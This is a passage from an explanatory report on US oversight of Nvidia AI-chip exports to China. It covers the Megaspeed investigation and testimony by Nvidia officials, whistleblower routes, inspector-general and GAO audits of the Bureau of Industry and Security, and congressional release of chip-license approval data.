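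Megaspeed says its chief executive left the company on August 30, 2025. In September, Singapore asked the United States for help and received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline that labels allegations as allegations. The request may have arrived while the case was moving from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department, which could explain the poor response, but no document confirms that. As of December 1, 2026, there were no public charges in the case.

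The case drew wide attention because Huang acknowledged a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, who US officials reportedly believe worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, Huang told senators he did not believe it, and Singapore said it had not investigated her for espionage. Singapore found insufficient evidence of offenses over the declarations but gave her a stern warning. Nvidia's board brought Huang back eleven days after his resignation on November 11, 2026, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026).

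### Why the case moved

Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces a long extract from the *Times* story. Officials quoted in the story said the government transferred the case so that Kessler's dealings with Nvidia would not compromise it, although the headline could suggest that Nvidia got the inquiry stopped. The email did not end the case, and a criminal inquiry is a bigger threat to Megaspeed than a Commerce fine.

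The transfer may also have been routine. BIS can't prosecute anyone, so if the June inspection pointed to a crime, prosecutors would eventually have taken over. In their joint statement, the departments suggested this sequence but gave no reason for the transfer and didn't mention Teter's emails, Kessler's role or the pause. They said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in the press but didn't identify any.

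The reported dates don't show whether Teter's emails caused the transfer. The *Times* placed the emails in August 2025 and the halt in Commerce's work "late last year", so months may have passed between them, although its sources called the transfer quick. If prosecutors had asked for the case before Teter wrote to the agents, his emails can't have caused the transfer.

It is harder to judge whether Kessler acted improperly. The *Times* noted that agents sometimes talk to a company's representatives about matters involving that company. Nvidia also had a reason to call, because investigators had requested its records. But Teter was asking about a customer, Megaspeed, soon after speaking with it, so an agent could reasonably worry that whatever Nvidia learned would get back to Megaspeed. The agents were cautious and, by Teter's account, told him nothing useful.

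At his interview, lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted the government approached as a favor to Megaspeed's chief executive. Teter answered under oath that one "must consider the possibility", but this was a guess about Huang's motives. Nvidia responded that Teter's testimony reflected its commitment to working with the government on national security (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). A Justice Department official said on December 3 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

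Kessler and Teter were also in contact about licenses. In early 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler sent Teter draft national security conditions for H200 sales to China. Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly other Chinese companies, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several US agencies. Officials may sensibly ask whether buyers can meet a condition, but the episode shows a conflict in Kessler's job. He needed Nvidia's help to make the licenses work, while agents under him were supposed to investigate where Nvidia's chips went.

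The committee majority chose what to put in its summary, so the summary needs checking against the full record. The two House committees released the 183-page transcript on December 7, 2026. Sharpe Research compared it with 32 statements lawmakers had made about the interview. It judged 12 confirmed and 14 right in part or in substance, could not find three in the transcript, and could not check another three. It found none that the transcript flatly contradicted.

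### "Cases died inside Commerce"

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported a much broader allegation on December 3, 2026. According to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), investigators grew so frustrated in 2025 with interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. Dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Two weeks earlier, in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials had described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged failures to act on evidence of smuggling.

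Lutnick's spokesperson called the December allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). When the *Times* story came out in November, a Commerce spokesperson said the department was "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book".

The Departments of Commerce and Justice also pointed to results. They said that under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, and that monetary penalties in export control cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. The charges, at least, are easy to check because court filings are public.

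These figures don't disprove the allegation, because they count only cases that led to charges or penalties. If BIS had 40 open chip cases, of which six led to charges and 34 stalled, both the joint statement and the former officials would be right. The statement doesn't identify who did the work in each of the six investigations, so they might include some that agents had taken to the FBI to get around their own department. The penalty figure covers every kind of export violation, and one large settlement can inflate it.

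The allegation also has gaps. "Dozens" is vague, and export cases are often slow for ordinary reasons, such as foreign witnesses and staff shortages. An agent who loses an argument over a weak case may sincerely see the loss as interference. The detail about the FBI makes the claim hard to dismiss, because referrals to another agency leave records that an investigator can count.

### How strong each claim is

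In the table, "documented" means an official statement or other record supports the claim. "Sworn" means someone testified to it under oath, and "anonymously sourced" means it depends on people the reporters did not name. A grade describes the kind of evidence and doesn't guarantee that the claim is true.

| Claim | Grade | Reply or conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024, requested Nvidia's records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June | Documented | None |
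| Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 | Documented | Teter testified that it was October |
| Kessler directed Teter to enforcement officials, who declined to discuss the case | Sworn | Commerce says it acted by the book |
| Teter's August 2025 email cited Kessler's permission | Anonymously sourced | Teter's testimony supports the contact but not the exact wording |
| Kessler told agents to proceed by the book | Anonymously sourced | Neither side has published his reply |
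| The Justice Department leads a criminal investigation | Documented | No public charges as of December 1, 2026 |
| Officials moved the case to keep it from being compromised | Anonymously sourced | The joint statement gives no reason |
| Dozens of chip inquiries stalled, and agents took cases to the FBI | Anonymously sourced | Lutnick's spokesperson: "completely false" |
| Prosecutors charged seventeen defendants in six investigations | Documented | Leaves out stalled and closed cases |
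| Smugglers are getting Nvidia-powered computers into China | Sworn, by Huang | Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export law |

The dispute over when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed shows why the grades have limits. The government said in an official statement that it was June 2025, but Teter said he was "certain" that he ordered the block in October. He recalled that Nvidia employees had gone to check a site in Malaysia and been told they could not open the crates. If Teter is right, Nvidia left Megaspeed off its "no sell" list for about four months after federal agents had inspected the company. Even then, the block may have been incomplete, because Teter indicated that Nvidia might not have told the manufacturers that build its chips into servers and sell them in Southeast Asia.

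Huang and Teter also differ over what Huang knew. Teter testified that he told Huang of the block "right away", while Huang told senators on December 3 that he had learned the reason for it only that week. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter's testimony "absolutely" contradicted Huang's. According to Sharpe Research, the transcript supports a narrower claim, because Teter never said outright that he had told Huang the reason. The committees also published Huang's House testimony, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), so readers can compare the accounts.

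### What an outsider could have known

An attentive outsider could have known that chips were being diverted through Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported on March 3, 2025 that Singapore was looking into potential fraud in shipments of Nvidia chips. A year later, senators cited that story in a letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Banking Committee, about the alleged diversion of chips bound for the region. They also quoted BIS guidance that "self-blinding", or avoiding bad news about a customer, does not protect an exporter. The American inquiry was also partly known, since Greenwood and Cameron wrote in November 2026 that it had "resurfaced".

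Reuters reported that BIS posts for export control officers in China were vacant, that senior career employees had resigned, and that the acting director of the Office of Export Enforcement was retiring. These facts suggest slower enforcement, but they don't show whether the cause was a shortage of agents or an order to stand down.

On February 24, 2026, David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House committee that the government was stepping up its efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). But if CBS's sources are right, dozens of cases had barely moved for much of the year before. Peters may have been describing a real change, but nobody outside the government had the figures to check.

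Outsiders could not follow the case because the records request, Teter's emails, the pause and the transfer all happened in private. Nvidia's "no sell" list is internal, and the government had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so other suppliers had no official warning about the company. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was asked about that in November 2026, he replied that "Commerce has the pen".

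The joint statement also shows that the departments can disclose more when they want to. They revealed when the inquiry began, what investigators asked Nvidia for, and whom they interviewed, while the criminal case was still open. Presumably they judged that these facts would not harm the case. They left out the date of the transfer, which seems no more sensitive.

### How an insider can report interference

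The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bars agencies from punishing most federal employees for revealing what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement or an abuse of authority. A BIS agent who thought that a political appointee had stalled a case to please a company would probably be protected for revealing it.

The act's protection depends on whom the agent tells. It does not cover public disclosures that a statute specifically prohibits. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had gone to the press, because only a regulation, not a statute, had prohibited his disclosure. A BIS agent would have a weaker case because ECRA, a statute, makes investigation records confidential. The act therefore probably wouldn't protect an agent who gave a reporter the Megaspeed file. Saying that "cases died inside Commerce" is safer because it reveals nothing about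 any particular case. This helps explain why the press accounts include so few names and documents, which makes them hard for readers to check.

An agent can take the details to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that receives disclosures and investigates retaliation. The special counsel can take a retaliation case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order an agency to undo a punishment. But the president appoints the leaders of both the Office of Special Counsel and the board, and Trump removed the special counsel in February 2025, which may discourage an employee from accusing one of the president's appointees.

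Employees can also go to Congress. The website where the House Select Committee on the CCP posted *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) has an email contact for whistleblowers, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has a page for reporting waste, fraud and abuse. Congressional staff can request documents that a reporter could not get, but the agent has to trust them to keep the agent's name secret in a politically charged inquiry.

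People who work for chip companies have patchier protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. It could cover an Nvidia employee who believed the company had misled investors about smuggling, but not someone who reported only a breach of the export rules.

### The records that would settle the dispute

Teter's emails and Kessler's reply would show whether Kessler gave permission, what he permitted, and how quickly he told the agents to ignore any pressure. Kessler's messages with Teter before August would matter more, because an official can encourage a company in private and then write a proper reply for the record.

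The Justice Department's request for a pause would show who wanted the case moved and why. A July 2025 date alone would support the routine explanation. If the request cited Kessler's contact with Nvidia, it would confirm the account given to the *Times*.

BIS's case files from 2024 through 2026 would be the best evidence for the claim that dozens of cases stalled. Reviewers could count the open chip cases in each quarter, how long each went without an interview or a records request, and how many cases agents referred to the FBI. They would also need to see who turned down requests for travel, subpoenas or charges, and what reasons they gave. If cases slowed only as agents left, understaffing would be the likely cause. Written refusals from Lutnick's office in well-supported cases would be much more damaging. BIS could publish the quarterly counts without naming suspects.

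Nvidia's records could resolve the conflict over June and October. The company should be able to show when it added Megaspeed to the "no sell" list, who approved the change, and whether it accepted new orders from Megaspeed after the June inspection.

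## What have inspectors general and government auditors found?

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, can already demand many of the records that the public can't see. Between September 2024 and June 2026, they published five reports on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes its rules, licenses exports and checks on them afterward. The auditors found that BIS followed its rules when approving licenses but often failed to follow up on goods it had chosen to inspect abroad. None of the reports covers a chip decision made in 2025 or 2026.

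### Who the auditors answer to

The president appoints the Commerce Department's inspector general, with the Senate's approval, and can remove that person at any time. Before doing so, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice under the Inspector General Act and, since 2022, detailed reasons.

The head of GAO, the comptroller general, is much harder to remove. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, and the president fills this post with the Senate's approval too, but the term lasts 15 years. Congress can remove the comptroller general by impeachment, or by a joint resolution for specific causes such as neglect of duty. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, leaving the post for President Trump to fill.

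Commerce OIG must keep both the secretary of commerce and Congress "fully and currently informed", according to its *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026). The secretary has general supervision over the inspector general but may not stop an audit. OIG chooses many of its own topics, considering requests from Congress among other factors. GAO does most of its work because a law requires it or someone in Congress requests it. It wrote its June 2025 report on BIS for Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer.

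Both offices can see far more than the public can get under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). OIG has a right to the Commerce Department's records, including license files and officials' messages, and can subpoena documents from companies such as Nvidia. But it generally can't force people outside the department to testify, including the many employees who have left BIS.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can demand records from any federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. The president or the White House budget director can block such a suit over certain internal or law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would seriously impair the government's work. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets GAO see license information but forbids its staff from sharing confidential details with anyone except Congress.

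Neither office can easily investigate the White House. OIG's authority covers only Commerce programs. GAO sued in 2002 to learn whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met, but a trial judge dismissed the case and GAO did not appeal. Congress has since confirmed GAO's right to sue for records, but the president can still block a suit.

OIG and GAO can only recommend changes. BIS must send OIG an action plan within 60 days of an audit, and an agency has 180 days to tell Congress what it is doing about GAO's recommendations. BIS may refuse a recommendation, as it did in 2026.

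### License approvals

The most favorable audit is Commerce OIG's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). Auditors randomly sampled 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022. They checked whether the licensing officer had followed the required steps for each application. These included confirming who the parties were, whether the buyer could lawfully receive the item, and whether the stated use was normal for that kind of product. The officer also had to consult the other departments and get a senior colleague's approval. The auditors found no license that BIS had approved contrary to the regulations.

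They reported a margin of error of zero, which claims too much for 76 files. If 3 percent of the approvals had been improper, a simple random sample of that size would still have missed all of them about one time in ten:

0.97⁷⁶ ≈ 0.10

Three percent of 17,801 licenses is about 530, a rough figure because the auditors deliberately included extra Hong Kong cases in their sample. The result is still reassuring about routine licensing, but it doesn't rule out a few hundred mistakes.

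A bigger limitation for AI chips is that the sample ended on September 30, 2022, a week before the first chip rule, so it contains no licenses issued under the AI chip controls. It also leaves out applications that BIS refused or left undecided.

The same audit criticized an exemption in that first chip rule. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States normally counts as exporting it to that person's country. BIS exempted the newly controlled chip technology, so an American company could share it with a Chinese engineer working in the United States without getting a license under the rule. Officials had decided that access to foreign talent was worth the risk.

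In October 2023, OIG asked BIS to consider a plan to stop the technology from reaching China. BIS declined, partly because public comments supported the exemption. OIG replied that BIS had never asked the public about such a plan. In August 2024, BIS accepted OIG's recommendation to take action and said it would do more outreach to companies. But its senior officials told the auditors BIS had no program to test whether companies' safeguards worked.

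GAO's June 2025 report examined cooperation between departments and found problems that a check of individual files could easily miss. Officials at the other reviewing departments said that BIS had sometimes removed license conditions they had all agreed on, without consulting them. BIS responded that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other departments before changing conditions.

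This finding matters for the Gulf chip sales because they depend on confidential license conditions. If BIS dropped a condition without consultation, the Defense Department might not know, and the public almost certainly wouldn't. GAO finished its work before the Commerce Department announced the sales, so its report is not evidence that BIS has changed the conditions on them.

GAO also found that BIS had no long-term staffing plan. The bureau's last plan, from 2016, was meant to guide spending through fiscal 2022, but BIS stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials couldn't confirm what had happened to it because everyone who had worked on it had left.

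GAO's December 2024 review of the chip rules was milder. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, senators had asked GAO to study whether the 2022 rule was effective, including how well agencies and allies cooperated. The report mostly described how officials wrote the rules, what companies found hard about following them, and what BIS did to help. It made no recommendations and did not establish whether the controls had slowed China's military.

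BIS holds companies' product plans and customer lists, which the law keeps from the public. Commerce OIG's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a simulated attack that OIG staff ran on BIS's networks to test whether it could keep hackers out. BIS "could not detect our attacks until we intentionally acted to trigger alerts", OIG staff wrote in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Even then, BIS failed to shut them out, so a company might reasonably worry more about hackers getting its information than about a FOIA request.

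### Inspections in China that never happened

The other two OIG audits are about inspections abroad. In a post-shipment verification, a US official visits a buyer to see whether an exported item is where it should be and used as promised. Specialists at BIS choose the shipments, and officers stationed overseas usually make the visits. The specialist then proposes one of three ratings:

- "Favorable" means that the buyer is following the rules.
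- "Unfavorable" means that there are signs of misuse or diversion.
- "Unverified" means that the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or had disappeared.

Either bad rating should put the buyer on an internal watch list, so that licensing officers review its next application more closely. An unfavorable rating should also start a preliminary investigation, which BIS calls a lead.

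Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 23, 2026) covers all 642 verifications that BIS approved for goods sent to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 through 2024. Exporters made about 9.35 million shipments there in those years, so BIS picked roughly one in 14,600 for a visit.

That ratio makes BIS look worse than it should, because the 9.35 million include farm goods and many other products that BIS has no reason to inspect. BIS had objected to a similar comparison in an earlier audit. A fairer comparison would count only controlled goods, but OIG did not publish that figure.

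The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in BIS's case system, including 23 that officers had never carried out. For most of the other 76, the visit had taken place but the specialist had not submitted the result, though BIS guidance requires submission within 5 or 10 days. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years.

Because of these delays, BIS had not opened leads in five cases that needed them, and in 13 cases it had not put buyers with bad results on the watch list. A Chinese company could therefore have failed or avoided an inspection and then applied for another license without extra scrutiny. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because the case system can't send reminders. BIS then reviewed the 13 cases and added the buyers to the watch list, opened leads, or did both.

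The 23 missed visits concerned goods worth about $1.75 million, but the public can't tell what the goods were or whether they included AI chips. BIS reviewed a draft and asked OIG to redact details from the public version that BIS considered sensitive for enforcement. For example, OIG disclosed that two of the missed visits involved $664,000 worth of one type of item but blacked out the type.

There is a reasonable case for these redactions, since a list of goods that BIS had failed to track could help smugglers. But BIS was asking to withhold part of the evidence of its own failure. OIG could have said whether any of the goods were advanced chips without naming a buyer or product.

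BIS agreed to both of the audit's recommendations but rejected OIG's conclusion that its enforcement in China and Hong Kong was inadequate, saying that inspections were only one part of enforcement. That is a fair objection to OIG's broad wording, because the auditors did not assess BIS's criminal cases or fines. BIS also said it was fixing "the last administration's weaknesses". Most of the audited period fell under President Biden, but the first year and a quarter fell in Trump's first term.

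### The same problems with Russia

The audit of controls on Russia and Belarus suggests that these problems were not limited to China. Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published on May 4, identified 676 checks related to the two countries in fiscal 2022 and 2023, including pre-license and post-shipment visits. The auditors reviewed 157 of them: all 132 with bad ratings and 25 with good ones.

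In 111 of the 157 cases, BIS's case system lacked supporting records such as invoices or photographs. When the auditors asked, specialists found more documents for 79 of these cases, but for seven they found nothing, not even the officer's trip report. The auditors chose few good cases, so these figures mainly reflect BIS's problem cases.

Follow-up was weak here too. BIS had not opened a lead in 7 of the 38 unfavorable cases. Of the 94 unverified cases, 15 never led to a watch list entry, and another 19 led to one only after the auditors asked. One entry took 706 days, although BIS told the auditors that entries should take a matter of days.

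The auditors also interviewed the eight specialists who chose the shipments and found that they had no common method. One searched the last 12 months of exports, another searched the last five years, and most did not say whether they used BIS's guidelines on what to prioritize. The specialists worked through millions of shipping records with manual searches and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

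BIS blamed limited resources. It had 11 export control officers and one analyst stationed in ten places around the world, plus two agents who traveled from the United States. It also argued that its checks worked, because almost 20 percent did not have a favorable result. But in most of those, the officer couldn't complete the check. Only 38 of the 676 checks, or about 6 percent, found signs of a violation.

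OIG and BIS disagreed most sharply about how many high-risk shipments BIS should inspect. OIG asked BIS to work out an appropriate number. BIS refused, saying that the number depended on the administration's priorities and on where officers could go, and that an arbitrary target would encourage staff to rush. OIG has the better argument, because BIS already sets yearly targets for its checks and could base them on an estimate of risk.

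OIG had also planned to examine how BIS punished violators, but it dropped that part for lack of finished cases. BIS had opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus and closed only seven. The auditors said a case generally takes four or five years. A lack of visible progress therefore doesn't by itself show that someone interfered with the dozens of chip inquiries that allegedly stalled in 2025. But auditors who wait for cases to close could miss the ones that someone had blocked.

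### What BIS agreed to change

BIS or its parent department accepted most of the recommendations in the five reports.

| Report | Recommendations | Published response |
|---|---|---|
| OIG, September 2024 | One: reduce the risk of chip technology leaking to China | BIS agreed and promised outreach to companies |
| GAO, December 2024 | None | None needed |
| GAO, June 2025 | Four, including a long-term staffing plan, better information for reviewing departments, and consultation before changing license conditions | Commerce agreed to all four |
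| OIG, May 2026 | Six, on how to choose, record and follow up checks | BIS agreed to four; OIG counted a fifth as done because BIS was already working on better software; BIS rejected the sixth, on the number of checks |
| OIG, June 2026 | Two: monitor verifications from start to finish, and report on them to the assistant secretary | BIS agreed to both |

In 2020 OIG found that specialists used different methods to choose shipments and that some checks stayed open for years. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but in the later Russia audit, OIG found that the resulting guides explained how to enter data and gave specialists too little help in deciding which shipments to inspect. Six years after the first audit, OIG again recommended written procedures.

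### What the auditors did not examine

Auditors compare what an agency did with what it was supposed to do. BIS guidance gives specialists five days to submit a bad inspection result, so an auditor can count how many were late. There is no comparable standard for how many H200 chips the United States can safely sell to China. An auditor could check whether BIS enforced its 50 percent cap on H200 sales, but would have no obvious way to judge whether 50 percent was the right limit.

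In its 2024 audit, Commerce OIG examined whether BIS was managing the risks that followed from the decision to exempt chip technology shared inside the United States, but it "did not assess the merits of that decision". It noted that the White House's National Security Council and three other departments had taken part in the decision. GAO's lawyers have separately given an opinion on the AI Diffusion Rule, but it concerned the rule's legal status.

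The auditors did not study lobbying either. A license could pass the 2024 audit even if a company's chief executive had persuaded a senior official to approve it and the official had told the licensing officer to go ahead. The audit was designed to detect carelessness and missed steps, and an officer under pressure from above might still check the buyer, consult the other departments and get the right signature.

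OIG's investigators are better placed to look for improper influence, because they deal with individual misconduct and can compare an official's messages with the license file. GAO could also ask a narrower policy question, such as whether BIS had a written risk assessment before it loosened the H200 controls. Neither office could easily find out what Huang told Trump in private, or why Trump then made his announcement, unless someone at Commerce kept a record.

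Congress once required inspectors general to review export controls every year, but that mandate has lapsed. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General now has to balance audits of the Bureau of Industry and Security against audits of the census, weather satellites and broadband grants.

### The new chip evaluation

Commerce OIG has begun to pay more attention to chips. Its March 2026 work plan includes a review of whether BIS "established adequate oversight measures" for exports of advanced computing equipment to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In October, its *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2026) made national security and American business interests one of its three main themes. The previous year's themes were technology, core services and spending.

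The Gulf review could show whether BIS can reliably tell if Humain and G42 are meeting their license conditions. Its stated purpose does not include examining whether the government should have approved the sales, or why it did.

Commerce OIG has also announced an evaluation of BIS's overall oversight of advanced computing chips. The announcement probably came in November 2026, since it was not among the newest entries on OIG's report list on November 5. The evaluation overlaps with the planned Gulf review, and the two may be the same project.

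On December 2, Representative Zoe Lofgren asked OIG to widen this evaluation to cover the conduct of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his senior officials. According to the House Science Committee Democrats, she raised questions about investments and asked OIG to find out whether Lutnick told Kessler, the head of BIS, to intervene in the Megaspeed investigation on Nvidia's behalf. She also asked for a "full accounting" of the damage to economic and national security. Commerce has said it strictly followed the rules in handling Megaspeed.

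OIG could answer some of these questions with records it has a right to see. Messages between Lutnick and Kessler would be the obvious place to start on Megaspeed, and the department's ethics office should know whether it tracks officials' investments. Lofgren's question about trades by Trump and his family is harder because OIG has no authority to audit the president, though it could look for signs that those trades affected decisions at Commerce.

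Lofgren's request would also change the kind of work OIG is doing. An evaluation normally looks at whether a program works, while most of her questions are about what particular people did and why. OIG might do better to open a separate investigation and leave the evaluation as it is, so that a dispute over Lutnick's conduct does not delay its findings on how BIS tracks chips.

Two earlier requests raised similar issues. In one, from December 2025, lawmakers asked OIG to investigate whether Lutnick was promoting AI data centers that could enrich his family, according to *Warren, Dean, Democrats Urge Commerce Department Watchdog to Investigate Lutnick Family’s Conflicts* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Earlier that year, a Commerce spokesperson had said that Lutnick fully complied with his ethics agreement.

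On February 11, 2026, House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026) asked for an investigation of Trump's May 2025 decision to approve the export of 500,000 advanced chips to the Emirates. They cited reports that Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser and controlling shareholder of G42, had bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company a few months before the decision. Trump told reporters he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. OIG does not have to act on such letters.

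Even if OIG accepts Lofgren's request, the answers may come late. OIG took about 30 months to complete and publish the Russia audit and 23 months for the China audit. BIS spent about three months of each audit preparing its reply to the draft. At the same pace, an evaluation that began in November 2026 would appear between October 2028 and May 2029, around the end of Trump's term. OIG can publish urgent findings sooner in a short management alert. In 2026 it issued three such alerts about a trial run for the next census before finishing its evaluation.

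### An acting inspector general

Duane Townsend, whom the Senate has not confirmed as inspector general, would decide how to respond to Lofgren. In January 2025, Trump removed about 17 inspectors general across the government without giving Congress the required notice. The administration argued that the Constitution lets the president remove inspectors general at will. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the removals were unlawful but did not reinstate them.

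The inspector general's office at Commerce already had an acting head in 2024, before those removals. That year, members of a House committee asked for an outsider to run the office until it had a permanent inspector general, according to Vote Smart, a site that archives politicians' statements. The committee was looking into allegations of whistleblower retaliation in the office and described its findings as preliminary.

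Townsend signed a report in December 2025 as acting inspector general, but a year later Lofgren's office described him as a Commerce official "performing the duties" of the job. Federal law limits how long someone can serve in an acting role, and agencies often use that phrase once the limit has passed. The change in title may mean that Townsend has passed the limit.

A temporary head can use OIG's access to records but has less protection than a confirmed one. The president can choose a replacement without removing a Senate-confirmed official, and a temporary head who wants the permanent job has a reason not to anger the White House. After the removals of 2025, even a confirmed inspector general might worry about angering it.

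There is no sign that Townsend has been lenient with BIS. Under his leadership, OIG published two harsh audits in 2026 and announced the chip evaluation. But those audits covered fiscal 2020 through 2024, and BIS could blame the previous administration for much of what they found. The chip evaluation will be a harder test of OIG's independence if it covers decisions by Lutnick and Kessler, who are still in office.

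## What can Congress find out?

Members of Congress can demand many of the records that the auditors see. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) entitles some members to license files, and a 2025 law requires a yearly report on applications to sell to blacklisted companies. Committees can also question witnesses in private or at public hearings, and can compel them to attend. They used most of these powers in November and December 2026, and in the process published the most detailed figures yet on AI chip licenses for China.

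### The right to see license files

Congress's right to see license files comes from section 4820(h), which also keeps them from the public. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, any information that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) obtains under ECRA or the export regulations "shall be made available" to a committee of "appropriate jurisdiction" when its chair or ranking minority member asks. The ranking minority member, who is the senior member from the party that doesn't control the committee, can therefore get license files without the majority's consent, which is rare in Congress. The Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees clearly qualify because they oversee export controls, but BIS could dispute a request from another committee.

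BIS could also dispute which records the section covers. BIS plainly "obtained" what Nvidia wrote in an application, but it is less clear that the word covers what officials wrote to each other, such as the Defense Department's recommendation on a license or a message from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler. A committee would reply that nothing in the section authorizes anyone to withhold information from Congress.

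A committee that receives confidential information may publish it only if the full committee decides that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest", which in practice takes a majority. A ranking member who can read every H200 license still can't release one over the majority's objection.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, used this power on July 23, 2026, in a letter to Kessler about chip factories, or foundries. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had used an intermediary to order possibly millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. In January 2025, BIS therefore told foundries to presume that an advanced chip needs an export license unless they have carried out certain checks. But the presumption depended on the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren argued that when Commerce stopped enforcing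 that rule, foundries could again make chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries.

Warren asked for documents and information about this loophole by August 7, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Anything BIS sent her under the section would be confidential, so the public might not have seen even a complete answer. BIS's November rule on remote access addressed part of the problem Warren described by leaving foundries fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls. BIS had other reasons to write that rule, and its timing alone doesn't show that her letter had any effect.

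ECRA sets no deadline for answering such a request and no penalty for ignoring it. A chair can follow up with a subpoena, but a ranking member usually can't issue one alone. Whether a ranking member could sue is uncertain. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let a group of House Democrats sue under a different law that entitles minority members to agency records, in a dispute over the lease of a Trump hotel. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the Democrats dropped it in 2023, and the Court then vacated the D.C. Circuit's ruling. A ranking member whose request is ignored must therefore rely mostly on publicity and help from the majority.

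### The 879,868 chips

The same section lets a committee publish export data when its majority wants to. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS tables listing approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said he was exercising his own authority under ECRA. The section does not let a chairman publish alone, but committee members voted that day to make the documents public, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

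The figure of at least 879,000 chips counts approvals rather than sales. It includes AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, and many of the buyers are not labeled as linked to the Chinese military. A summary by Appel (2026), *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*, wrongly said that Nvidia had sold that many chips to companies with such links. The House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote only that the approvals included some for "Chinese Military Companies like Alibaba and Tencent".

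The committee named four buyers as military companies. Approvals for sales to them add up to 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total, based on the figures in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The table below combines those figures with the breakdown in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved | Named by the committee as a military company |
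|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed | Yes |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 | No |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed | Yes |
| All others | 307,868 from both suppliers together | | No |

The "link" to the military is a listing by the Defense Department. The department can list companies that China's military owns or controls, as well as companies that contribute to the Chinese defense industry through civilian work. Listing mainly limits the Pentagon's own dealings with a company and does not forbid exports to it. A listed company may still pose a serious risk, but the listing doesn't show that the military would use the chips. Bloomberg Law reported that the department added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their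 licenses. Officials couldn't have considered those listings when they approved the licenses, though they could have known the facts that led to them.

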